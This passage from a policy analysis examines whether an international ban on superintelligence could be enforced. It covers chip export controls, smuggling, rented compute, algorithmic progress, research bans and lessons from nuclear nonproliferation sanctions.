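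The extra time gives the coalition more chances to intervene, even if its intelligence services are no better. Suppose, for illustration, that the coalition has a 50 percent chance of finding and stopping the project in each year of the run. A run of 116 days then has an 80 percent chance of finishing, but a run of 3.2 years has only an 11 percent chance, which is below the 20 percent at which the outsider in the earlier example gave up.

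Very small stocks of chips are nearly useless for a project like this. At the same speed, the 16 H100s that the draft agreement leaves unmonitored would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and almost 2,000 years to complete the larger run.

The same arithmetic suggests that a coalition without China would struggle to enforce a ban. On paper, the 1 million H100-equivalents that Huawei could make in 2028 with Chinese memory would complete the run in 12 days. Huawei's chips perform worse in practice, but even at a quarter of the assumed speed the run would take less than seven weeks. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make about a hundred times as much computing power that year. That gap matters to a government that wants to stay ahead of China, but the success of a ban depends on the absolute amount of computing power China has.

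### Denying rented chips

Companies can easily get round a ban on buying chips by renting them. In the mid-2020s Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers. Renting can also overlap with smuggling. In *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, Tang (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, sells Chinese firms computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia and is also suspected of diverting chips to China.

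A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts renting. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count as one, as The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains, so a customer cannot avoid the threshold by spreading its work across them.

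The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. If a foreign data centre later starts to serve such customers above the threshold, its operator needs American permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters must check that data centres know who owns their customers. Separately, most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

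A ban on superintelligence would need a much lower threshold than the American rule, which is meant to slow China at the frontier. At the speed assumed above, 750 H100s would take 42 years to complete the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about a month to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI team's draft agreement. A company could therefore stay below the American threshold and still exceed that ceiling. The draft agreement's inspections are meant to catch such runs in member states, whoever the customer is.

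Denying outsiders rented chips has a large advantage over denying them sales, because a company can cut off a renter once it discovers who the customer is, but usually can't recover a chip it has sold. Identifying the customer is difficult, however, because an outsider can rent through a subsidiary or an intermediary in a member state.

### What export controls on China have achieved

American export controls on China are the closest thing to a test of exclusion. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the United States and several allies also restrict sales of chip-making equipment and important components.

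*Diversion and resale* estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China, about a third of the country's total computing power. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI combines two estimates to reach this figure. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or disappeared, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases to reach about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each probably sells, and gives about 700,000. The first estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts between 10 and 80 percent.

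Trade records also suggest large-scale chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with smuggling. The think tank CNAS (2025) gave a lower estimate of about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

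Smuggled chips have not been prohibitively expensive. In two alleged cases for which *Diversion and resale* gives prices, buyers paid about 1.3 times the manufacturer's price in one and about twice that price in the other.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* argues that smuggling is unlikely to bring Chinese companies close to the largest American companies, which have millions of chips. But 100,000 H100s, about 15 percent of the central estimate, would be enough for the four-month run in the example. A government would first have to gather them from many owners.

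A coalition that included China could probably limit chip smuggling better than the United States does now. Selling smuggled chips is legal in China, so smugglers have a large and fairly open market there. As a member, China would have to close that market, and smugglers would need to find buyers in smaller countries. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onwards, which the United States does not do today.

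The controls have had a clearer effect on the chips China makes for itself. Huawei's best chip of 2026 has about half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's software is also much less mature than Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips. Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

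Chinese models trail American ones by much less than the gap in chips would suggest. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Methods spread more easily than chips, and Chinese developers also seem to have used chips that the controls were meant to deny them. *The Indian Express* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open models suggesting that their developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. The six-month estimate shows that a country can be close behind its rival with far fewer chips, but it doesn't prove that the controls failed, because nobody can observe how far behind China would be without them.

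The United States has not applied the controls consistently either. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. Rules issued in January 2026 capped these shipments at half the number of chips sold to American customers for domestic use, required independent testing and imposed a 25 percent tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The change followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive.

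China was reluctant to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. In March, PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026) described reports that Beijing would let them in, but Beijing later restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. By November around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, and several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive said it was no longer shipping them, and gave no reason.

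The policy could change again. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump has suggested the United States might allow sales of Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. A coalition would face the same pressure from companies that lose sales, and its members would have to resist it for decades.

### Whether controls speed up self-sufficiency

Huang argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that some American officials came to a similar view, expecting H200 sales to slow China's drive for independence while the United States kept its newest chips to itself. Companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei revenue and many users who find faults in its software. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue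 to reach $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

The reply to Huang is that Huawei is short of equipment and memory, and more customers would not help with either. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Epoch AI's study supports his first point. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind through 2030, because Chinese factories cannot get EUV machines and China probably won't produce its own advanced lithography machines until after that date. China also pursued self-sufficiency even when the United States was willing to sell it the H200, which counts against Huang's argument.

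The reply is convincing about the race between Huawei and Nvidia, but it gives less reason to think a ban would work. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. For comparison, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the whole world's stock had passed 15 million. Controls on China might therefore delay a large domestic supply by years without preventing it, and they may have made China more determined to build one.

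The argument is much weaker for other outsiders. China already had a chip foundry, memory makers and several chip designers when the controls began to have an effect. A smaller country would have to build most of these industries from nothing, with nobody willing to sell it the machines.

### How existing chips age

Export bans leave outsiders with the chips they already own. MIRI's team expects these stocks to shrink because chips break down with use and become obsolete, but gives no figures for either process.

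According to Epoch AI, developers stop using a leading chip for the largest models a median of 3.9 years after its release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years for individual designs. They stop because better chips have come out, and the old ones remain in wide use for other work. An outsider that cannot buy the better chips has no reason to retire its old ones. It uses more electricity for the same work and falls further behind anyone with new chips, but a training run that was possible on the old chips in 2026 is still possible in 2032 if they still work.

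Physical breakdown would shrink the outsider's stock of chips, and its effect depends on how many chips the outsider starts with. If one chip in ten failed each year and the outsider couldn't replace any, the 3.2-year run on 10,000 chips would take almost 3.9 years. Starting with fewer than about 3,300 chips, the outsider could never finish the run, because all the chips would wear out first.

A large stock would stay useful much longer. If an outsider began with 660,000 H100s, the central estimate of the number smuggled into China, it would still have about 230,000 after ten years at the same failure rate, enough to complete the run in about 50 days. A coalition would therefore have to bring a large stock under control rather than wait for it to wear out, as it could with a small one.

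## How the barrier wears down

A shortage of chips becomes less of an obstacle even if the outsider never gets another chip, because better training methods let it do more with the ones it has. Suppose a project needs k times as much training compute as an outsider can muster, and algorithmic progress divides that requirement by g each year. After t years the outsider is short by a factor of k ÷ gᵗ, and the barrier disappears when gᵗ equals k. It therefore lasts

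**t = ln k ÷ ln g**

years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Barrier | g = 1.5 | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 5.7 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
| k = 100 | 11.4 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |

Raising the barrier tenfold adds 2.1 years if g is 3 but only nine months if g is 20, however high the barrier already is. Slowing progress can add more time. A tenfold barrier at g = 1.5 lasts longer than a hundredfold barrier at g = 3.

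An outsider can also wait for better methods before it starts. In the earlier example, an outsider with 10,000 chips needed 3.2 years for its training run and had an 11 percent chance of finishing before the coalition stopped it. If it waits two years at g = 3, the run takes about four months and the chance of finishing rises to 78 percent. Even at g = 1.5, waiting one year raises the chance to 23 percent, just above the 20 percent that the outsider in the first example needs before it will try. This assumes that the coalition can detect the run but not the preparations.

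### How fast methods improve

The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and others, 2024). Using models from 2012 to 2023, it estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. It covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text.

Newer estimates are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, so they could compare models with no tests in common. They estimated how much extra compute improves capability within a family of models, and attributed the remaining improvement to better methods. Aaron Scher, who also worked on MIRI's draft agreement, used a simpler approach in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each score on an index of AI capability,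 Scher found the least compute any model had needed to reach it, and measured how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. It fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the results. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these studies and adds its author's best guess.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and others | 3× | 1.5–64× |
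| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6× | 2–50× |
| Ho and colleagues, direct comparison | 10× | 2–400× |
| Scher, overall judgement | 20× | 2–200× |
| Epoch AI, overall judgement | 10× | 2–50× |

The ranges are wide because developers rarely publish how much compute they used. Scher points out that the main method of Ho and colleagues depends on only 12 models from Meta's Llama series. Scher's own method gives falls of between twofold and 30,000-fold per year, depending on the level of capability. One commenter took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable, but still expected roughly a 13-fold fall over the following year on the same measure. On all these estimates, g has recently been at least 2 and probably well above 3.

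Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. At g = 3, a discovery of that size would shorten the time any barrier lasts by almost two years, probably with little warning.

### Whether an outsider could keep up the pace

Most of these figures measure how quickly developers match a capability that some model already has. Matching a capability is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because developers can train a small model on a large model's output, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. But Epoch AI notes that distillation only makes existing capabilities cheaper.

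If the leading states stopped before anyone had built superintelligence, an outsider would have no superintelligence to copy. It could probably approach the leaders' last models at roughly the catch-up rate, but would then have to make any further advances itself. This is an inference, because all the estimates come from years in which the leaders kept advancing.

An outsider with few chips may also gain less from new methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures how much more compute a small modern model needs when improvements are removed. Together, the improvements tested saved less than a factor of ten. For the larger training runs of 2023, the paper extrapolates a 3,360-fold saving since 2012. Two changes account for 88 percent of that saving on a logarithmic scale: the move from an older type of network to the transformer,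 and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both save more compute in larger runs. In runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total saving over a decade might be only 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year.

An outsider with thousands of chips isn't small in this sense, since a single H100 performs 10¹⁶ FLOP in 20 seconds at the speed assumed earlier. More importantly, much of the measured progress came from running the same few ideas at ever larger scale, which an outsider with a fixed stock of chips can't do. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

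Having few chips also makes it harder to find good ideas. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good in small tests and fail in large ones. An idea can also look bad in small tests but work at large scale, so a developer that can run only small tests may discard its best idea.

The evidence for this view is thin, however. Gundlach and colleagues used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP in their experiments, and extrapolated to runs as much as around 100,000 times bigger. They also didn't test better data, which may matter more than better algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) reports a small-scale test in which data contributed more than model design to the gains between 2019 and 2025. Epoch AI adds that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier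 to explain by better data than by scale. Anyone can download some of the best collections of training text.

MIRI expects that a state with little compute would need many years of research to cancel the coalition's advantage, but gives no figures. For a hundredfold barrier, this holds if g is 1.5 but not if g is 6. For an outsider working alone beyond the frontier, a g between 1.5 and 3 seems more plausible than 10 or 20, but that is a guess.

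### Open models, stolen models and migrating researchers

Outsiders start with all published research and all the open-weight models already released, whose trained weights anyone can download. A treaty can't withdraw either. Downloading a model saves an outsider from having to train it, which helps the poorest outsiders most. Training DeepSeek-R1 used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take 16 H100s almost 16 years but 10,000 H100s only nine days.

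Open-weight models were close behind closed ones in 2025. In Scher's data, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65 on the capability index in late September, less than three months after the first model to do so. The true lag may have been longer, because the data leave out closed models whose training compute nobody outside the company can estimate well. Still, if the leading developers stopped, an outsider could probably start from a model no more than a year behind theirs.

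A government that stole a closed model's weights would immediately have the model's full capability, and would need only enough chips to run it. The draft agreement could make theft easier, since it sends foreign inspectors into the data centres where companies keep their models. Scher and colleagues accept that verification may leak sensitive information. But a thief can't steal a more capable model than members have built, which is a reason to stop well before anyone gets close to superintelligence.

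Researchers know methods their employers have never published. If a few of them joined an outsider and brought methods worth a threefold saving, a hundredfold barrier at g = 3 would last 3.2 years instead of 4.2, and their later work would shorten it further. Scher and colleagues estimate the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. David Luan, when he was head of an Amazon research lab, thought fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a very large compute budget to build a leading model. Since a halt would end the work these people do now, an outsider could make attractive offers to many of them. MIRI calls this talent flight and thinks even a few departures could matter.

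### AI systems that do AI research

If AI systems took over AI research, g could rise sharply. Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on the returns to research, which are 1 if doubling the total research effort so far doubles training efficiency. If the returns are above 1, each improvement makes the AI researchers productive enough to reach the next one sooner, while progress slows down if they are below 1.

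According to Epoch AI, published estimates of the returns fall on both sides of 1 and have two faults that bias them in opposite directions. They assume that g has been 3, and a figure nearer 10 would raise the returns several-fold. But they also count gains from larger training runs as the work of researchers, which makes the returns look higher than they are. According to the same analysis, a shortage of compute would probably prevent a runaway, but there is still about a 15 percent chance that fully automated research would improve efficiency 100,000-fold in a year. At that rate a hundredfold barrier would last less than five months. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of training data would slow a runaway without stopping it. These forecasts are about full automation, and their numbers are rough.

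An outsider that used AI to automate its research would still need chips. It would have to divide them between running the AI researchers, testing their ideas and training the next model, so automation would help a large outsider more than a small one.

It could also undermine the draft agreement because the draft lets people keep using existing models. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think it obvious that the models of the time could substantially advance work towards superintelligence. That judgement is now more than a year old. If the models in use when a treaty begins can do serious AI research, the coalition will have to police how people use them as well as what they train. Scher and colleagues expect this to be much harder, which is one of their main reasons for wanting an early halt.

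### When restraint helps outsiders

When some countries burn less oil, its price falls and other countries burn more. Climate economists call this "leakage." If the first group cuts emissions by 100 tonnes and the others add 20, the leakage rate is 20 percent and global emissions still fall by 80 tonnes.

Even a low leakage rate could defeat a ban on superintelligence. Suppose a halt leaves members with a million chips they no longer need. If 1 percent of those chips reach a single outsider, it has the 10,000 chips of the earlier example. With 10 percent, it has 100,000 and can finish the same run in 116 days.

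None of the treaty proposals estimates how much would leak, so it can only be inferred. Members might have fewer spare chips than a ban on large training runs suggests, because they could keep using chips to run existing models. The draft agreement also lets the Executive Council cap how many chips the factories make. If every major chipmaker were inside the coalition and members enforced the export ban, a fall in chip prices would do little to help outsiders.

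The controls would leave some gaps. Smuggling would become more profitable because chips would be cheap inside the coalition and scarce outside it. The most dangerous period might come before the treaty took effect, when companies that expected a ban could still legally sell their surplus abroad. Members could prevent these sales by starting export controls before the limits on training.

Export controls on chips don't stop researchers from leaving. If a halt abolished thousands of well-paid jobs, outsiders could hire experienced people for less than they cost today. MIRI proposes that the coalition fund jobs in safer research for former AI developers, which would also make them more expensive for outsiders to recruit.

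A halt could also slow outsiders down, because they would no longer get new methods and open models free from the leading developers. For an outsider that depends heavily on these, the slowdown could begin even before anyone enforces the ban.

### Banning the research

MIRI's draft would restrict research to reduce g directly. Scher and colleagues call this "normally a bad idea" but think a limit on computing power would not hold without it. At g = 3, the clusters the draft leaves unmonitored would have to shrink from 16 chips to one in two and a half years to keep the same margin of safety. Eventually, ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to matter. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden discoveries and about kinds of AI that need far less computing power than today's.

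*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* instead proposes reviewing the compute ceiling at least once a year and lowering it as methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year (g = 3), a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ within five years, and outsiders could ignore it.

Under MIRI's draft, an international office sorts restricted research into work that members may allow under monitoring and work they must prevent. Members may not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. The wording is meant to cover, for example, a company in one country that employs someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

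These duties fall on governments. MIRI's discussion of non-members also describes obligations not to assist that "travel with people", so a researcher who moved to a non-member country to continue banned work would risk arrest. But the draft article doesn't make this a crime. Members would have to pass laws that apply to their citizens abroad, and could arrest only offenders who came home, visited another member or were handed over.

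There are precedents for most of this. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone produces it, even in a private company. American law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors to disclose or use their own inventions. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California voluntarily ruled out some dangerous genetic experiments. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills.

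The nuclear precedents are weaker than they look, because a bomb also needs rare material that governments can guard. An AI researcher can do some useful work with an ordinary computer. Encryption may be a closer comparison, because it also requires little more than a computer. The United States treated encryption as a military export until 1996 and then gave up most of that control.

Enforcement would probably work best against large projects. Scher and colleagues think that determined intelligence services would notice an effort with many researchers and chips, but concede that a different approach to AI might need only a few people and common hardware. Millions of people have basic training in AI, too many to interview. A ban could still slow progress a great deal without catching everyone, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, and few could share what they found.

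The objection that the ban is illiberal is harder to answer. A government that tracks and interrogates researchers could use the same powers against its critics. In the United States, the ban on teaching and publishing might also be unconstitutional. In 1979, the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy violates free speech. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse parts of the agreement, and propose narrow powers and international oversight. They also reply that superintelligence could give a handful of people far more power than any research ban would. That reply will persuade only those who think superintelligence is likely to arrive without a ban. The stronger argument is that if research continued, the coalition would have to monitor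 ever smaller computers, which would intrude on many more people.

The ban has the least effect on the researchers who matter most in this case, those who already live and work in a capable country outside the coalition. No member can license, interview or arrest them there. The coalition can deny them chips, foreign colleagues and new methods from abroad, but it can't stop them from developing their own. Nobody has measured g for this case, the rate at which these researchers improve their methods without outside help.

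## What sanctions can and cannot do

Researchers in a country outside the coalition work with their government's permission and often with its money. Economic sanctions pressure that government by cutting off trade, loans, payments or travel. The threat of sanctions gives it a reason not to start a project. Sanctions imposed during a project deprive it of money and supplies and make the rest of the country poorer. A promise to lift them gives the government a reason to stop. In the earlier inequality, the threat adds to the expected punishment dP, lost supplies raise K, and promised relief raises B.

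Jacob (2023), who studied the nuclear programmes of Iraq, Taiwan, Libya and Iran, argues that sanctions can change a policy only by limiting a government's resources or affecting its motives. Export controls on chips mostly limit resources. Sanctions on an outsider's oil or banks work mostly through motives, because the government has to decide that the project isn't worth the economic losses.

### How often sanctions work

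In the best-known count, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott judged that sanctions had worked in 40 of 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, about a third, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*. The course notes *Sanctions Effectiveness* report that the political scientist Robert Pape accepted only five of those successes. He thought military force had settled many of the others. CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019) puts the academic consensus on the success rate at about 40 percent for conventional trade and financial sanctions, and about 20 percent for most narrower ones, such as bans on luxury goods.

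The success rate of sanctions also depends on their goal. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, reports full or partial success in about 40 percent of human rights cases, and much higher failure rates when the goal is to change a specific policy or destabilise a regime. Sanctions aimed at ending a superintelligence project would be an attempt to change a specific policy.

Sanctions usually do economic damage even when they fail. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) draws on a database of 1,547 cases since 1950 and describes how expectations of sanctions have changed. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, economists tended to think sanctions would force Iraq out within a year, while many political scientists doubted it. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, scholars in both fields expected sanctions to hurt Russia but not to make it leave.

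Counts of imposed sanctions leave out the governments that gave in to the threat of them. Suppose 40 governments would start a forbidden project if nobody threatened them. The threat deters 30, the other ten start anyway, and sanctions then stop one of the ten. Imposed sanctions succeed only 10 percent of the time, but the policy has prevented or ended 31 of the 40 projects. The low success rate is to be expected, because the ten governments that started knew they would face sanctions and were willing to accept them.

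This argument needs a test. Nobody can observe the 30, so a supporter of sanctions could use the argument to excuse any number of failures.

### Miller's test

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) examines whether the threat of American sanctions has deterred governments from seeking nuclear weapons. If the threat works, it should deter only governments that depend on the United States and believe the threat. Miller argues that they had good reason to believe it from the late 1970s, after Congress had passed laws requiring penalties. If the threat did deter them, sanctions imposed since then should have fallen mainly on states with little to lose, and should usually have failed.

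Miller compared countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, compiled a new list of American nonproliferation sanctions, and studied the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes in detail. As predicted, only insulated, inward-looking regimes pursued nuclear weapons after the late 1970s, and sanctions did not halt their programmes. Nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's profile of him, *Nicholas Miller*.

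Miller later expanded the work into a book, *Stopping the Bomb*, which Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) discuss in *Roundtable XI-9*. He counts 22 cases in which the United States sanctioned a programme already under way, only three of which succeeded. One reviewer, Matthew Fuhrmann, compares judging sanctions by these cases to judging speeding laws by the number of tickets police write, which ignores everyone who slows down.

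In the 1970s the NPT was also still new, and the main nuclear exporters formed a group to restrict sales. Fuhrmann and another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, point out that the effects of these changes are hard to separate from the effect of American sanctions. Miller replies that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the NPT already existed. He adds that export limits would not explain why states aligned with the United States no longer started programmes while other states still did.

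Miller's measure of dependence raises a further doubt because it includes trade, aid and American troops stationed in the country. Troops and aid give Washington something to withdraw, but they also protect the country, so its government may have felt less need for a bomb. Protection can't be the whole explanation, because South Korea and Taiwan had it when they started their nuclear programmes. That it may have contributed still matters for AI, because an ally's protection can replace a nuclear arsenal but not the wealth that a government might expect from superintelligence.

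### Governments that gave way and governments that didn't

South Korea and Taiwan began work on nuclear weapons before Congress passed its laws, and Miller thinks neither expected sanctions. Both relied on the United States to defend them against a hostile communist neighbour, and both gave way to American pressure in the 1970s. Washington also stopped or limited foreign sales of uranium enrichment or plutonium extraction technology to both countries.

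Taiwan did not give in at once. Macdonald suggests that its government may have believed the American threats but wrongly thought it could hide the work. It may also have feared that the United States would abandon it whatever it did, in which case complying would have gained it nothing.

In Miller's account, imposing sanctions can stop a programme already under way if the government misjudged the risk of sanctions when it started. It may have expected none, as South Korea and Taiwan did, or milder ones, as Iraq and Iran did. A coalition that announces its penalties in advance removes most of the chance of such a misjudgment. It should deter more governments from starting, but those that start anyway will already have accepted the penalties.

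A state may stop pressing a target whose help it needs, as the United States did with Pakistan. American sanctions in 1977 and 1978 failed to end Pakistan's nuclear programme. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Washington wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviets, so the Carter and Reagan administrations overlooked the programme and gave Pakistan military aid. Andrew Coe, another of the reviewers, argues that such offers did not restrain Pakistan because it expected to receive them whether or not it stopped. Miller thinks a better offer, such as a stronger formal alliance, might have worked.

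The United States made a deal with Pakistan to keep its arsenal opaque. Bell et al. (2023) list this among the achievements of American policy, but Pakistan tested its weapons openly in 1998. Such a deal has some value for nuclear weapons, because a secret arsenal puts less pressure on neighbours to build their own. It would be useless against superintelligence, which would be just as dangerous if its builder kept it secret.

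North Korea had little trade with the United States to lose. By 2023 nearly every country had some sanctions on it, according to Felbermayr and colleagues, but it still had nuclear weapons. In *From Crisis to Opportunity*, Millar, Lopez and colleagues (2020) find that sanctions had limited success when the United States also offered economic and political incentives. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years. But the United States repeatedly delayed the benefits it had promised, including the easing of sanctions, North Korea secretly began to enrich uranium, and the agreement collapsed in 2002.

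American sanctions alone had little effect on Iran's nuclear programme. The United Nations added its own in 2006, and in 2011 and 2012 the United States and the European Union targeted Iran's oil exports and its access to international finance. Iacoviello explains that they blocked payments to Iran's central bank instead of pursuing the ships carrying its oil, and that this deterred buyers around the world. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme in return for relief.

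People disagree about whether this was a success. Supporters of the agreement point out that Iran was complying when the Trump administration withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Opponents thought the limits were too weak and did not last long enough. Iran later exceeded the limits, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

North Korea and Iran are poor examples for a ban that fails if anyone succeeds, since North Korea built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions. MIRI nonetheless calls both good historical examples of how to deal with states that pursue a forbidden technology. South Korea and Taiwan would support its case better.

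### Why relief has to be believable

A government has little reason to give in if it expects the sanctions to continue regardless. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller argues that the United States has taught its adversaries to expect this. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, but the sanctions stayed in place, and in 2003 the United States overthrew its government. Libya gave up its programmes in return for sanctions relief and informal promises about its security. Eight years later, a NATO air campaign helped to overthrow its ruler. The United States reimposed sanctions on Iran while Iran was still keeping to its nuclear agreement.

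An outsider that gave up an AI project would have similar doubts. Iacoviello sees little prospect that the restrictions on China's access to advanced chip-making technology will end, whatever China does. Such controls can still slow a project, but they give a government no reason to change its policy. MIRI's draft has the same weakness, because the coalition would still deny chips to a state that stopped building but didn't want to join.

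Supplying chips as sanctions relief would also be dangerous if the outsider later resumed its project. MIRI instead proposes giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses. The coalition could withdraw this access, which makes the offer safer for the coalition but less attractive to an outsider, because the outsider would have to trust the coalition not to cut it off without cause.

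### Other partners and divided senders

Sanctions do less damage if the target can trade with somebody else. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, members of the League of Nations restricted its credit and arms supplies, but not its oil trade, because they feared the cost to themselves and a wider war. Italy stockpiled goods, diverted its exports, called on citizens to give their gold wedding rings to the state, and held out until the League's members gave up.

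Russia has had more powerful partners. Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues estimate in *The Global Sanctions Data Base—Release 4* that the cost of Russia's trade with India, China and Turkey fell, which may offset the effects of Western sanctions and could even leave Russia better off overall.

The countries imposing sanctions also have to stay united. The United States and Europe acted together against Iran in the early 2010s, but their cooperation has since declined steeply, according to IAI, an Italian institute for international affairs. Companies that lose sales also press their governments to ease the restrictions. The United States revoked its "AI diffusion rule", which restricted exports of advanced chips, after companies lobbied against it, according to IGCC's *Between Power and Promise*.

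Governments also rarely use their harshest sanctions. Felbermayr and colleagues found that complete trade bans covered about 3 percent of all pairs of countries in the early 1990s, but have covered less than a tenth of a percent since 2003. They suggest that governments avoid such bans because of the collateral damage. An outsider might therefore doubt a coalition's threat to isolate it completely.

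Sanctions by a coalition led by the United States and China would have fewer gaps than most, because a target could not turn from one to the other. But either might protect a useful partner, as the United States protected Pakistan. It might hold back if it expected the other to protect its own partners in return. Coe argues that this is why the United States and the Soviet Union both opposed the spread of nuclear weapons during the Cold War, even to their own allies.

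### Which outsiders depend on the coalition

MIRI bases its case for sanctions on the claim that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with and technology from the United States, China or both. It expects economic incentives and access to AI technology to persuade most of them to join, with sanctions for those that still refuse. MIRI gives no trade figures, but such dependence is plausible for many of the relevant countries.

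Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for defence and trade, much as South Korea and Taiwan did in the 1970s. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia trade heavily with both powers, and their new data centres run largely on American chips. Most of these countries would also lose little by giving way. Few of them have companies that train the largest models, so they would be giving up a possible future industry rather than an existing one.

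India is a harder case. It trades heavily with both powers, but it tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998 despite American opposition, and the United States has waived sanctions on it more than once. The United States would probably hesitate to punish India over AI if it wanted India's help with something else.

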